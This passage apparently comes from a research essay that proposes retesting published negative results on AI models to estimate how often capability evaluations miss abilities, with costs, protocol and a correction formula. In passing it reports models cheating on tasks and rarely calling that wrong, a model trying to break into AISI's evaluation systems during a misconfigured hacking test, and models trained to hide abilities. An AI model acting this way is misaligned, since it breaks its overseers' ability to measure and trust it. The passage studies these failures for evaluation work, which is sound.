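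A critic could object that the comparison fails because a drug stays the same while AI keeps changing. By the time someone has retested a model, a better one has replaced it, and the old negative result no longer matters. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) partly supports this view. It argues that claims about what a system can or cannot do are often highly sensitive to new releases, while findings about people and institutions may stay useful for longer.

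However, a result can be out of date without having been false. A particular version of a model is about as fixed as a molecule, and a company deciding whether to release it needs to know what it can do. The critic is right only about papers that draw conclusions about "AI" in general.

A more practical objection is that AI researchers don't need to borrow an estimate of F, because they could measure it themselves. This is hard to dispute, but nobody seems to have published such a measurement.

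### A study that would measure the share

Researchers would draw a random sample of published negative results and retest each one on the same model version, using a stronger protocol fixed in advance. Some existing work has parts of this design. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues retested a negative result, but they chose it because it was famous, and they used a different model. Fucci (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering Studies*, tried to repeat 18 studies from two conferences, but used their original methods and did not select them for negative results.

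Gringras and Salahshoor have built something close to the list that the researchers would sample from. They sorted the conclusions of 18,574 papers into positive and negative, and left rerunning the tests to future work. Their list probably includes only about 60% of the relevant papers in its main subject areas, so the researchers would need to add others. It also wouldn't cover the safety tests that companies run on their own models, which would need a separate sample because both π and a could be quite different for them.

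A sample of 200 negative results would be large enough for a useful answer. If 30% of them were false, the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points. With 100 tasks per paper, ten runs per task and $10 per run, the computing would cost around $2 million, a twentieth of what Burt and colleagues assumed for Phase II studies of one drug. Many tests would cost far less than $10 per run, since answering a medical question takes fewer tokens than breaking into a network.

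For each paper, the researchers should start by repeating the original test. If the model now passes with the original method, the reversal is due to chance or an unnoticed change rather than better elicitation. Repeating the test may be difficult. Fucci tried to repeat 18 studies, but only five were complete enough to run, and none of the five fully reproduced the original results. Gringras and Salahshoor found that only 1.2% of 3,052 papers reported every relevant setting, such as the prompting method and whether the model had tools. They also cite a review which found that about half of 159 papers in leading medical journals gave the exact prompt.

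The stronger protocol should then be the same for every paper. Researchers might turn reasoning on, provide standard tools, allow ten attempts, and raise the token budget until the model stops solving new tasks. If they adjusted the method for each paper until something worked, they would try hardest on the results they already doubted. Fine-tuning belongs in a separate analysis because it can teach the model new abilities.

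Experts should check the tasks for faults before they know how the model did. Even then, they will disagree about some tasks. When OpenAI reviewed SWE-Bench Pro, AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of its 731 tasks broken, while human software engineers judged 249 broken.

The researchers would also need to read the transcripts of successful runs, as AISI does for the capability results it publishes. Asking the model isn't enough, because in AISI's experiments, models that had attempted to cheat described it as wrong less than half the time.

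Impossible tasks could serve as a placebo, because any success on one must come from cheating or faulty grading. AISI once set such a task by accident when it misconfigured a hacking test. The model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. Researchers who set impossible tasks on purpose would need very secure systems.

The fraction of results that the rerun reverses, R, is not yet the false-negative share. The stronger protocol will still miss some abilities, and some successes will be false. If the protocol detects a fraction r of the abilities that the original tests missed, and produces false successes in a fraction φ of the other cases, then

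F = (R − φ) / (r − φ).

If the rerun reverses 20% of the results (R), r is 90% and φ is 10%, then F is 12.5%. Researchers could estimate φ from the impossible tasks and r from models they had trained to hide an ability, although ordinary models may fail for other reasons. If r is unknown but false successes are very rare, R is a lower limit on F.

Withdrawn models could ruin the study, because results that depend on them can't be rerun. Suppose only 60 of the 200 results can be rerun, and 18 of those reverse. That is 30% of the 60, but the share of all 200 could be anywhere from 9% (if none of the other 140 would reverse) to 79% (if all of them would). The missing results would also tend to involve older models, so there would be little reason to expect them to reverse at the same rate as the rest. Researchers could avoid most of this problem by sampling new papers every month and rerunning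 the tests before companies withdraw the models.
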